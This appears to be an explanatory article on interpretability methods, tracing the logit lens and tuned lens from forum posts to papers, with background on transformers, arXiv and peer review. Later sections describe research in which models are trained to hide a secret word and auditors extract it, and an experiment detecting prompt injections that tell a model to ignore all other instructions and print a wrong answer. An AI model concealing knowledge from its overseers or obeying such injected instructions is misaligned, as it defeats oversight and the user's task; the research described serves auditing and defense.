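# Interpretability techniques first posted on LessWrong and later published as papers

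## Transformer internals, forum posts and peer review

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and produce a probability for every possible next word. Several of the field's methods first appeared as posts on LessWrong, a public web forum, or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, and were published as papers months or years later. The earliest is the logit lens of 2020, which reads provisional predictions from a model's middle layers. Later methods include causal scrubbing, which tests explanations of a network; sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into simpler parts; and activation addition, which changes what a model writes by altering its internal values while it runs.

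To follow these methods from post to paper, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model turns text into predictions and how forums, preprint servers and conferences handle research.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use often, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version has 12 layers. The example here is the last token, "is", in the input "The capital of France is".

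The model looks the token up in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. The token's vector is called its embedding and has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the **residual stream**, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

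Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each computes an update and adds it:

new stream = old stream + update

After 12 layers, the residual stream at "is" equals the starting vector plus 24 updates, and a researcher can study what each update contributed.

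Before each part reads the stream, the model normalizes the stream's vector by subtracting the average of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. Without the learned step, (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because normalization keeps the pattern of the entries but removes their overall size. A vector of fixed length added to the stream from outside therefore has less effect where the stream is already large.

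After the last layer the model normalizes once more and applies the **unembedding**, a linear map from the 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary token. These scores are the **logits**. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To write text, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

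The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at earlier layers, which is possible because the stream keeps the same length from the first layer to the last. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) contrasts it with linear probing, in which researchers train a separate small classifier for each layer on labels they supply, such as parts of speech. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses for its own task. The logit lens needs no labels or training, but it assumes that the middle layers encode information in roughly the same form as the last layer.

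### Altering activations and measuring the effect

An **activation** is an internal value, or vector of values, that a network computes while processing an input. Examples include the residual stream at one position and the output of a single MLP. Activations vary with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training.

In **ablation**, researchers remove an activation to see whether it affects the output. The crudest kind sets the activation to zero, and a milder kind sets it to its average over many inputs. Both can give later layers a value they would never normally receive, and the output may then get worse more because the value is unusual than because information was lost. **Resampling ablation** reduces this problem by substituting the activation from another input. If a component outputs 4 on the sentence under study, averages 3, and outputs 2.5 on another sentence, the three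 methods replace the 4 with 0, 3 and 2.5. The component does produce the resampled value, though the value may still fit badly with the rest of the sentence.

A **linear direction** is a vector *d* of length 1 in activation space. The amount of an activation *h* along *d* is the dot product *d* · *h*. For *h* = (3, 4) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), this is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding 2*d* to *h* raises the amount to 7 without changing the part of *h* perpendicular to *d*. Many interpretability methods rely on the hypothesis that models represent concepts, such as sentiment or a topic, as linear directions, so that a dot product measures a concept and adding the direction strengthens it. The extent to which this is true has to be tested by experiment.

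**Cross-entropy loss** is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In the three-token example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token is "Paris" and 2.41 if it is "Rome". **Perplexity** is e^(loss), so a loss of 0.41 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.5. A model that guesses evenly among all 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.82 and a perplexity of 50,257.

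**KL divergence** compares two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, over the same tokens:

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over tokens of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

The divergence is zero only when *P* and *Q* are identical. If *P* gives two tokens 0.5 each and *Q* gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.14 with natural logarithms, or 0.21 bits with logarithms to base 2. Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the 0.14 to 0.13, so the order matters.

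An intervention can change a model's predictions a good deal without changing its average loss. For example, an ablation might make the model better on some tokens and worse on others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. KL divergence from the original model's output does reflect the change. **Loss recovered**, a common summary metric, has the same weakness as average loss. It is the share of a model's advantage over a baseline that remains after an intervention. If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the baseline 5.0 and the altered model 3.4, the altered model has kept 1.6 of an advantage of 2.0, so loss recovered is 80%.

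### Posting and commenting on the forums

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can open an account and comment, but moderators review each newcomer's first post or comment and may reject it. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the standard is particularly high for new users who write about AI. Established users can post without prior approval, though their posts are automatically screened for unlabelled AI-written text, as the site's team describe in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*.

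LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with more karma (accumulated points) count for more. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can mark an objection as worth reading but wrong.

The LessWrong team launched the narrower Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers who work on keeping advanced AI in line with human values. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, in 2021 only some 50 to 100 members could post or comment there directly. Anyone else's submission waits up to three days for a decision, during which anybody can read and discuss it on LessWrong.

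That FAQ lists immediate publication and a distributed rating of quality among a forum's advantages over journals, and compares the rating to peer review. The rating only loosely resembles peer review. A commenter may find a serious error within hours, faster than any conference review, but nobody is assigned to check the work, and the author can ignore objections without delaying publication.

A comment thread is also an imperfect record. The moderator Ruby, who first wrote the *LessWrong FAQ* in 2019, explains that authors with enough karma (50 for a personal post, 2,000 for one on the front page) may delete comments under their own posts, so critical comments may have been deleted. Authors can also edit the post itself. In *New versions of posts in Map and Territory*, the site's developers announced a revision history for the posts of two books, because many comments there criticized wording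 that had since changed. They planned to extend it to everyone. Without a revision history, a dated edit note or a comment quoting a sentence no longer in the post may be the only sign of a change.

### arXiv and its numbered versions

Most machine learning papers first become public on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers shared before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject check that a submission is in the right category and likely to interest researchers. The checks are quick, and *Volunteer Moderators* says that if nothing looks wrong, the paper goes up without the moderator doing anything. Moderators can move a paper to another category or decline it, for reasons of form or tone as well as substance, as happened to the grokking analysis, a study of how a small network learns arithmetic. They do not referee the results or send the author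 comments. The Decoder reports that the computer science section now relies on outside peer review to filter survey and position papers, but ordinary research papers are exempt.

arXiv keeps a dated history of each paper. The first public text is version 1, or v1, and each replacement adds one to the number. According to *Submission Version Availability*, every version keeps its date and stays public permanently, and a withdrawal adds a new version without a text but leaves the older ones in place. The title and the list of authors may change between versions. A link without a version number leads to the newest text, which can mislead a reader who wants the original.

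*To replace an article* explains that authors cannot change a version once it is public because any silent edit would in effect carry the earlier date. Authors are also asked to state what they changed in a comments field, but the page's examples are as brief as "typos corrected, references added", so readers still need to compare the two texts to see exactly what changed.

### Reviewers, rebuttals and ICLR

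Peer review begins when authors submit a paper to a journal or conference. A journal editor can ask for several rounds of revision, with no fixed end date. Conferences, which matter more than journals in computer science, make decisions on a set schedule and give authors a few weeks to respond. Many conferences also host workshops, which are short meetings on a single theme. A **workshop paper** is usually shorter, gets a lighter review and often stays out of the official proceedings, so its authors can later submit a fuller version elsewhere. Reviewers may not give workshop papers much credit. In a model review from ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, the reviewer criticizes a submission for building on a workshop paper whose conference version had been rejected.

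ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the largest machine learning conferences and unusually open. It publishes the reviews, the authors' replies and the decisions, even for papers it rejects (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*). Three to five reviewers usually read each paper, write comments and give it a score. The authors then answer in a **rebuttal**, a formal response that can correct misunderstandings or report new evidence, and they may upload a revised paper during the discussion. Reviewers may ask for extra experiments, though ICLR's guide limits these to ones that test the existing results more thoroughly. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then writes a recommendation based on the reviews, replies and discussion, not on the scores alone.

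Most review scores don't change after rebuttals. Among the ICLR 2025 reviews that Kargaran and colleagues tracked, 75% of scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Rebuttals may not account for all of that difference, since the strongest predictors of a changed score were the reviewer's own initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers occasionally face pressure from outside the review process too. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, somebody leaked reviewers' identities, and ICLR received reports of threats and attempted collusion that made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores.

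The public record is also incomplete, because OpenReview, the website that hosts the review process, shows only the latest version of each review. Readers can't see the original score or wording of a revised review, but earlier PDFs of the paper remain available.

### What a change between versions can prove

Readers can work out much of what changed and when by comparing a dated post, a numbered preprint, a set of reviews and a final paper. If an experiment appears in v2 but not in v1, the authors made it public between those two dates. Dates can also rule out a cause. ICLR 2026 was scheduled to send authors their reviews on 11 November 2025, so those reviews could not have prompted a comparison that was already in an October preprint.

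Dates cannot establish a cause in the same way. An experiment that appears after a review may have begun months earlier. A forum commenter or a colleague may have suggested it, a rival paper may have made it necessary, or the final version may have allowed an extra page. Kargaran and colleagues had more than 74,000 reviews, but they write that they cannot tell whether a revised paper improved because of the rebuttal, the review or something else.

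Reviews and author replies sometimes show whether reviewers prompted a change. If a reviewer requested an experiment and the next version includes exactly that experiment, the request probably prompted it. An author's reply such as "we have added this comparison, as you suggested" makes the connection explicit. Unless a review, an author's reply or another statement by an author confirms the connection, attributing the change to reviewers is an inference.

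## The logit lens, posted in 2020

On 31 August 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. In it, nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's middle layers as if each were the last. The resulting predictions often made sense, although GPT-2's training doesn't require its middle layers to hold readable predictions. nostalgebraist named the method the logit lens and warned that the activations probably contain other information that the method cannot show.

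### How to read a middle layer

Most of the post concerns the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position. Let h be the residual stream after some layer, LN the model's final normalization and W the unembedding. The lens computes

logits at that layer = W · LN(h)

probabilities at that layer = softmax(W · LN(h))

At the last layer, this is the model's ordinary output, and at an earlier layer it is the output the model would produce without the remaining layers. The post's plots left out the normalization's learned scale and shift, but later papers generally include them.

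A toy model with two numbers in its stream and three tokens, A, B and C, shows the arithmetic. Its unembedding has the rows (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C. Without normalization, each token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that token's row. Suppose the stream is (0.5, 1) in the middle of the network and (2, 0.5) at the end.

| Layer | Stream | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities |
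|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 1, −1.5 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| Final | (2, 0.5) | 2, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

The lens's top guess in the middle layer is B. Later layers then add (1.5, −0.5) to the stream, which changes the prediction to A. In the middle layer, A already ranks second of three, and the KL divergence of the final distribution from the middle one is a modest 0.43. nostalgebraist plotted the top guess, the rank of the final prediction, and the KL divergence, because the top guess alone doesn't show how close the runners-up are.

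### Early guesses and vanishing inputs

The post's main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. nostalgebraist plotted 20 consecutive tokens as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for every second layer, and each cell showed the lens's top prediction. The lowest layers often gave nonsense. Higher up, the predictions tended to be words of the right part of speech or register, and higher still they were plausible continuations, though some tokens skipped a stage. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it reached the correct "oregressive". The lens follows the model's own prediction even when that prediction is wrong. After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", the lens gave "million" and later a comma, which was also the model's final prediction.

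The other plots showed the same convergence. By the middle layers, the token the model would finally choose was usually among the leading candidates. The KL divergence from the final distribution fell fairly smoothly from the first layer to the last.

The input token disappeared far more abruptly. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the lens decodes the starting vector as the input token with near certainty. (When a commenter, oekenta, doubted that the matrices were the same, nostalgebraist cited the relevant lines of OpenAI's code.) After a single layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than the input. nostalgebraist had expected it to change gradually, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output. He suggested instead that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning each token into a guess about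 the next one and using the remaining layers to refine that guess.

The evidence for such a sharp break was weaker than the plot suggested, because KL divergence heavily penalizes confident errors. In the toy model, suppose the starting vector gives C a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The divergence of the final distribution from this one is 7.0. If the first layer only flattened the distribution to one third each, the divergence would fall to 0.58, even though the flat distribution contains no information about the answer.

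Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence does not behave like a distance, so a layer could be close to both the input and the output. nostalgebraist ran the new comparison, added a long section to the post, and thanked both commenters in a note at the top. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in so large a vocabulary. Some tokens were preserved better than others, with clear differences even among three commas in the same passage.

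This helped with a puzzle from the original version. nostalgebraist had given the model a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stops just before the second "plasma", a rare token that the model has to copy. The model predicted "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. If the model discards its inputs at once, it is hard to see how it could copy one so late. The new plots showed that the first "plasma" stayed unusually visible through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens for later use, but gave the counterexample of "G" and "PT", which were just as new in the GPT-3 passage and faded anyway. The overview at the top of the post still has the earlier, stronger claim that the model does not keep its inputs around.

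### Why the layers might share coordinates

The lens assumes that a network keeps its predictions in the same coordinates from layer to layer, but a network has no obvious need to do so. If the toy model swapped its two coordinates partway through and swapped them back at the end, its output would be identical. In between, though, the state (2, 0.5) would appear as (0.5, 2), and the lens would show 81% for B instead of for A. The commenter Chris Krapu asked why a given dimension should mean the same thing in different layers. nostalgebraist answered, "Because the model has residual connections."

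According to the post, two things together give a network a reason to move gradually towards its answer in one coordinate system. First, layers only add to the stream, so whatever a layer leaves alone stays in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the penalty is 12 for twelve weights of 1, but 144 for a single weight of 12.

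nostalgebraist saw that this explanation fits the smooth convergence better than the sudden loss of the input. Perhaps, the post suggests, the model keeps "plasma" in the form of "the kind of word that comes after plasma". But then each layer would have to learn that translation separately, and the earliest layers should give sensible guesses based on one word alone. Often they do, and about as often they give something like "Garland". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) later found that uncommon tokens dominate the lens's top guesses in early layers, and put this down to the lens failing to decode those layers, not to anything the model was predicting.

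Another commenter, evhub, proposed training a linear model to recover the input token from each layer, then checking whether the information sat in parts of the stream that the unembedding mostly ignores, where the lens would miss it. nostalgebraist liked the idea but doubted that such parts exist, since a model that has to fit 50,000 tokens into 1,600 numbers can hardly leave any of those numbers unused.

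### The 2021 notebook and GPT-Neo

On 17 May 2021 nostalgebraist added a second note to the post, linking to a new notebook of runnable code. In it, nostalgebraist applied the lens to models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. The notebook also includes separate analyses of what the attention and MLP parts of each layer contribute, and a modified decoder that nostalgebraist wrote "dramatically helps" with some models.

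The note does not include details of how badly the original decoder did on those models. In a later forum thread, Aryaman Arora described the notebook's results as decent for GPT-2 at various sizes and basically useless for GPT-Neo, where the lens gave very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The bigger GPT-Neo models did slightly better. Another participant pointed out that the lens worked on GPT-Neo if the decoder included the model's final layer as well as its unembedding. However, a transformer layer can do a good deal of computation, so a readable guess may come partly from that added layer.

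In the same thread, Arora also found that the embedding vectors of different tokens in the smallest GPT-Neo pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. The other participant traced this to one large vector that all the embeddings share. Decoding a GPT-2 embedding nearly always returns the token it came from, but decoding any GPT-Neo embedding returns the token with the longest vector. This may partly explain why the lens fails on GPT-Neo's early layers, but nobody in the thread tested whether removing the shared vector would fix the problem.

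*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported failures of the logit lens on two open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and added a learned correction for each layer. GPT-Neo has residual connections too, so these alone cannot explain why the lens works on GPT-2. Residual connections make it easy to keep shared coordinates, but some networks apparently drift away from them.

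### What the post left out

The post's clearest gap, by the standards of a paper, is related work. nostalgebraist wrote that the observation was new as far as they knew, and mentioned only one earlier transformer design for comparison. Years later, a commenter found that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, January 2020) had already described essentially the same technique.

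BERT is a Google model trained to fill in masked words, so it sees the text on both sides of each position. Kao and colleagues fed it complete sentences and decoded every layer with the model's output layer, which had been trained only on the last one. In most of the models they tried, this recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the middle layers. GPT-2's layers hardly ever look like their input. The difference in training probably explains this, since retaining the visible words helps a model fill in blanks, while GPT-2 must always produce the next word. Kao and colleagues did not think residual connections and normalization explained their result, because the larger version of BERT has both and did much worse than the smaller one, especially in its early layers.

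Their paper also measures accuracy systematically, averaging it over three standard datasets. nostalgebraist's post showed only a handful of passages, with no averages and no estimate of how typical the patterns were. The post's notebook partly made up for this by letting readers run the lens on any text they liked, though a commenter later reported that changes to a software library were affecting it. Riccardo Volpato noticed in the comments that GPT-2's handling of "plasma" resembled a pattern that others had found only in masked models, where a token's identity fades and then returns near the top of the network. Volpato asked whether this was already known, and thought it could make a paper if it wasn't.

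The post includes no causal tests. nostalgebraist read the model's activations but did not change them, so the plots cannot show whether the model uses what the lens finds. If "million" is the top guess in a middle layer, later layers may build on that guess, or they may overwrite it before it affects the output.

Researchers used the method anyway, and they cite the forum post directly, as they would a paper. One commenter guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature, but nobody supplied figures.

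### Uses and limits in 2025 and 2026

One current use is auditing models for things they know but do not say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets and then tried to extract them. One set of models, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, hints at a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. The researchers applied the logit lens to a middle layer and passed the most probable tokens to a second, smaller model, which had one guess at the word.

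The lens consistently improved the guesses, but simpler attacks that need no access to the model's internals worked better. One of the most effective was to start the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), techniques based on the lens were the best of the methods that read internal activations in two of the three settings Cywiński and colleagues studied, and sparse autoencoders were best in the third. An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's activations, so the lens is mainly useful to developers and to people working with open models.

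Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the kind of causal test that the original post was missing. They worked with Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, and compared the logit lens with a newer method called the Jacobian lens. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It multiplies the stream by a matrix J before the usual decoding:

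probabilities = softmax(W · LN(J · h))

Each layer has its own J. It records how a small change to the stream at that layer affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts.

In one experiment, Zahedi and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by adding a different answer's row of the unembedding to the stream at the last token. On each of four tasks, this worked for at least 90% of items from layer 6, 7 or 8 onwards. Random vectors of the same size worked at most 4% of the time. This is good evidence for nostalgebraist's explanation, at least in this model, because a direction added in an early layer evidently reaches the output mostly intact. However, the added vector was as large as the stream itself, so the test does not show that the model normally writes its predictions this way so early.

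The same directions worked poorly for changing what the model reasons from. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris". The researchers replaced the "France" direction in the stream at that token with the "Japan" direction, aiming to get "Tokyo". With Jacobian-lens directions, such swaps produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs at the best layer, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions at the same layer. For questions about which company makes a product, the figures were 45% with Jacobian-lens directions and 16% with logit-lens directions. The unembedding seems to be a much better description of how the model writes an answer than of how it stores a fact for use at later tokens.

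Zahedi and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens can show a word that the model is not using. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the model has to work out that the state is Texas. The lens shows "Texas" at the Dallas token and again at the end of the sentence, just before "Austin" appears. Over many questions of this type, replacing the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model did not use the state or country at the final position. The lens's output alone does not show this difference.

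The lens can also miss an answer that a model has already computed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to check whether models had settled on an answer before they finished writing out their reasoning, and compared it with Patchscopes, a method that decodes a vector by inserting it into a different prompt. At middle layers, the two agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 reasoning steps. In the rest, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. Some of these may not be real misses, since Patchscopes runs the vector through further layers, which could compute part of the answer.

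The Anthropic paper attributes the logit lens's poor readings in early layers to its assumption that every layer uses the same coordinates. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives more weight to the lens's restriction to the next word. At the end of "Michael Jordan", a model may well have retrieved "basketball", but the lens is likely to miss this because that word is unlikely to come next. The review notes that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a single position were only mildly better than the logit lens on the Anthropic paper's measures, so most of the Jacobian lens's measured gain came from counting later words too.

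The J-lens may not improve on the logit lens on GPT-2. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner compared the two methods on 60 prompts, using the model's own final prediction as the target. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The test covered only small models and estimated J from at most 150 text sequences, far fewer than Anthropic used. Still, the result suggests that GPT-2, the model nostalgebraist used in 2020, suits the logit lens unusually well.

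## The tuned lens, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, Nora Belrose and seven co-authors presented the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, or at FAR AI, a safety research organisation. The tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding but first passes the residual stream through a correction fitted separately for each layer. According to *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's home page for the accompanying software, Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman conceived the project. In the paper, the team also thanks nostalgebraist for discussions that led to it.

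### What the logit lens gets wrong

The logit lens had already failed on GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues found similar problems with BLOOM and the smallest model in Meta's OPT family. In more than half the layers of these two models, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token itself. This makes the output hard to interpret, because the top token may be a real prediction or only a leftover of the input.

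Even where the guesses look sensible, the lens can consistently give some tokens too much probability and others too little. To measure this bias, the authors averaged the lens's probabilities for each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. Errors that cancel out over the sample don't affect the result, but a consistent error does, such as the lens giving "the" an average probability of 20% when the final layer gives it 5%. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two EleutherAI models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

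The paper offers two explanations. One is that the lens leaves out everything the later layers would have added, which amounts to assuming that their updates average zero. In the earlier three-token example, the stream was (0.5, 1) in the middle of the network, and later layers added (1.5, −0.5) to reach (2, 0.5). If those layers add roughly the same vector regardless of the text, the update carries no information about this particular sentence, but leaving it out still makes the lens pick B instead of A. Adding a constant (1.5, −0.5) before decoding would fix the error.

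The other explanation is **representational drift**, meaning that a model may encode the same feature differently at different layers. The authors looked for drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance of the stream's entries (how much they vary and which of them vary together) at each pair of layers. Layer 4 introduced two entries with such large variance that they dominated the comparison. After the authors removed those two, the similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart. In many models, the covariance also changed sharply at the last layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

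### One affine map per layer

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The tuned lens applies one before the usual decoding:

logits at layer ℓ = W · LN(A_ℓ · h + b_ℓ)

Here h, LN and W mean the same as in the logit lens formula. The matrix A_ℓ corrects for drift, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing updates. If A_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

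Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model already holds the final state (2, 0.5), but rotated to (−0.5, 2). The logit lens computes logits of −0.5, 2 and −1.5 for A, B and C, so it gives B a probability of 0.90 and A only 0.07. A map that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) restores the vector to (2, 0.5), and the lens then gives A the correct probability of 0.81.

| Decoding of (−0.5, 2) | Vector decoded | Probabilities for A, B, C |
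|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−0.5, 2) | 0.07, 0.90, 0.03 |
| Tuned lens | (2, 0.5) | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

The researchers trained such maps while keeping the language model frozen. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence of the model's final distribution from the lens's distribution. In the toy case, the correction reduces this divergence from 1.64 to zero. Training doesn't use the text's actual next word, so the lens learns to match the model's mistakes too.

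Each map started as the logit lens. Training used gradient descent with momentum and ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. The text came from the models' own validation sets where available, and from the Pile, a large public text collection, for GPT-2 and BLOOM. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on one machine with eight graphics cards.

Keeping the model's unembedding greatly reduces the training needed. For the smallest GPT-2, a separate unembedding would have 50,257 × 768 weights per layer, or about 38.6 million, while A_ℓ has 768 × 768, or about 590,000. When the authors tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, training required more steps and larger batches and often ended with worse perplexity.

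The same map has to work for every token in every text, so although it can rotate, stretch and shift the stream, it can't look up a fact or copy a word from earlier in the sentence, as the layers it skips might. It also has no access to other positions, so a better guess from the tuned lens has to come from information already present at the current position, in a form an affine map can use.

### Perplexity, bias and transfer between layers

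The authors tested the lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, using about 16.4 million tokens of held-out text for each model. Its predictions had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens's for every model, and its results varied less across the Pythia models. On a passage from the paper that introduced transformers, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens did not.

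The tuned lens was likely to beat the logit lens, since its training started from the logit lens and directly rewarded a closer match to the final output. The more informative result is that one affine map per layer was enough, in models from several developers. For GPT-Neo, though, both lenses also kept the model's last transformer layer, which did some of the decoding. On the smallest BLOOM model, the tuned lens did substantially better both with and without that layer.

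They also tested each map on layers it was not trained for and measured the increase in loss, or transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B the penalties were generally low, especially between neighbouring layers, and tended to be higher where the covariances of two layers were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78). This fits the idea of gradual drift. Transfer was worse from layers with the two outlying entries to layers without them than in the other direction, probably because a map trained with those entries depends on them.

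An appendix tests the broader idea behind both lenses, that each layer refines a provisional prediction. It compares the updates made by every layer of Pythia 6.9B with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed slightly away from that direction, towards lower loss. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors of that length would rarely exceed 0.0006. The researchers also removed the model's 32 layers one at a time, and only removing the first did serious damage. nostalgebraist had found the largest jump in GPT-2's readings at the first layer too.

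### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens is trained, so it may rely on information that predicts the model's answer but that the model never uses. For example, the toy model's stream could include a third number that is 1 in French text and 0 otherwise, and that no later layer reads. If the model usually chooses A in French text for other reasons, the tuned lens can match the model's answer better by raising A's logit whenever that number is 1. Its prediction would be good but would reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

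The authors reply in part that a probe trained on correct answers can learn to solve a task the model itself can't do, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output and so gains nothing by being right where the model is wrong. This is an advantage, but it doesn't resolve the French example, where the shortcut still helps the lens match the model's output.

The stronger part of the reply is a causal test. Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They called this procedure **causal basis extraction**. They removed a direction by setting the amount along it to its average. In the earlier example of the vector (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an average of 2 would turn the vector into (1.2, 1.6). They then removed the same directions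 from the stream as the model ran and measured how much the model's final output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A shortcut like the French one would produce a direction with a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model, but there was no such direction. Removing even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is sensitive to some directions that the lens largely doesn't use.

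A direction could still affect the lens and the model differently, for example by making "dog" more likely in the lens and "cat" more likely in the model. To check, the authors applied resampling ablation, which they took from the Alignment Forum post on causal scrubbing, to the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M. They compared the resulting changes in log-probability for the lens and the model, giving less weight to rare tokens. The comparison ignores the size of the changes, so agreement is perfect even if every change in the lens is twice the corresponding change in the model.

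Agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, which is modest support. Together, the tests make it unlikely that the lens relies mainly on correlations the model doesn't use, at least in two fairly small models. They don't establish that any particular early guess is a step in the model's computation. FAR and EleutherAI describe the output as "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations", which is a claim about what information is available in the stream. The paper's term, "latent prediction", makes a stronger suggestion, that the model has already made the prediction at that point.

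Anthropic's Jacobian lens of 2026 puts a matrix in the same place in the formula, but derives it from measured effects on the final layer instead of training it to match the model's predictions. In the French example, the third number has no effect on the final layer, so the Jacobian lens would give it no weight. If later layers only rotated the stream back, the two methods would produce the same matrix. However, an average effect can be misleading for a particular sentence.

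### Detecting prompt injections

In the paper's most practical experiment, the researchers tried to detect **prompt injections**, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into a model's input to override the intended task. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine standard datasets. In the attacked versions, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer and passed these sequences to two standard outlier-detection algorithms. The algorithms were trained only on normal prompts, so they had no examples of the attack to learn from.

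The scores below are for local outlier factor, one of the programs. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline measures how far a prompt's middle-layer activations lie from those of normal prompts, without decoding them into tokens.

| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
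|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
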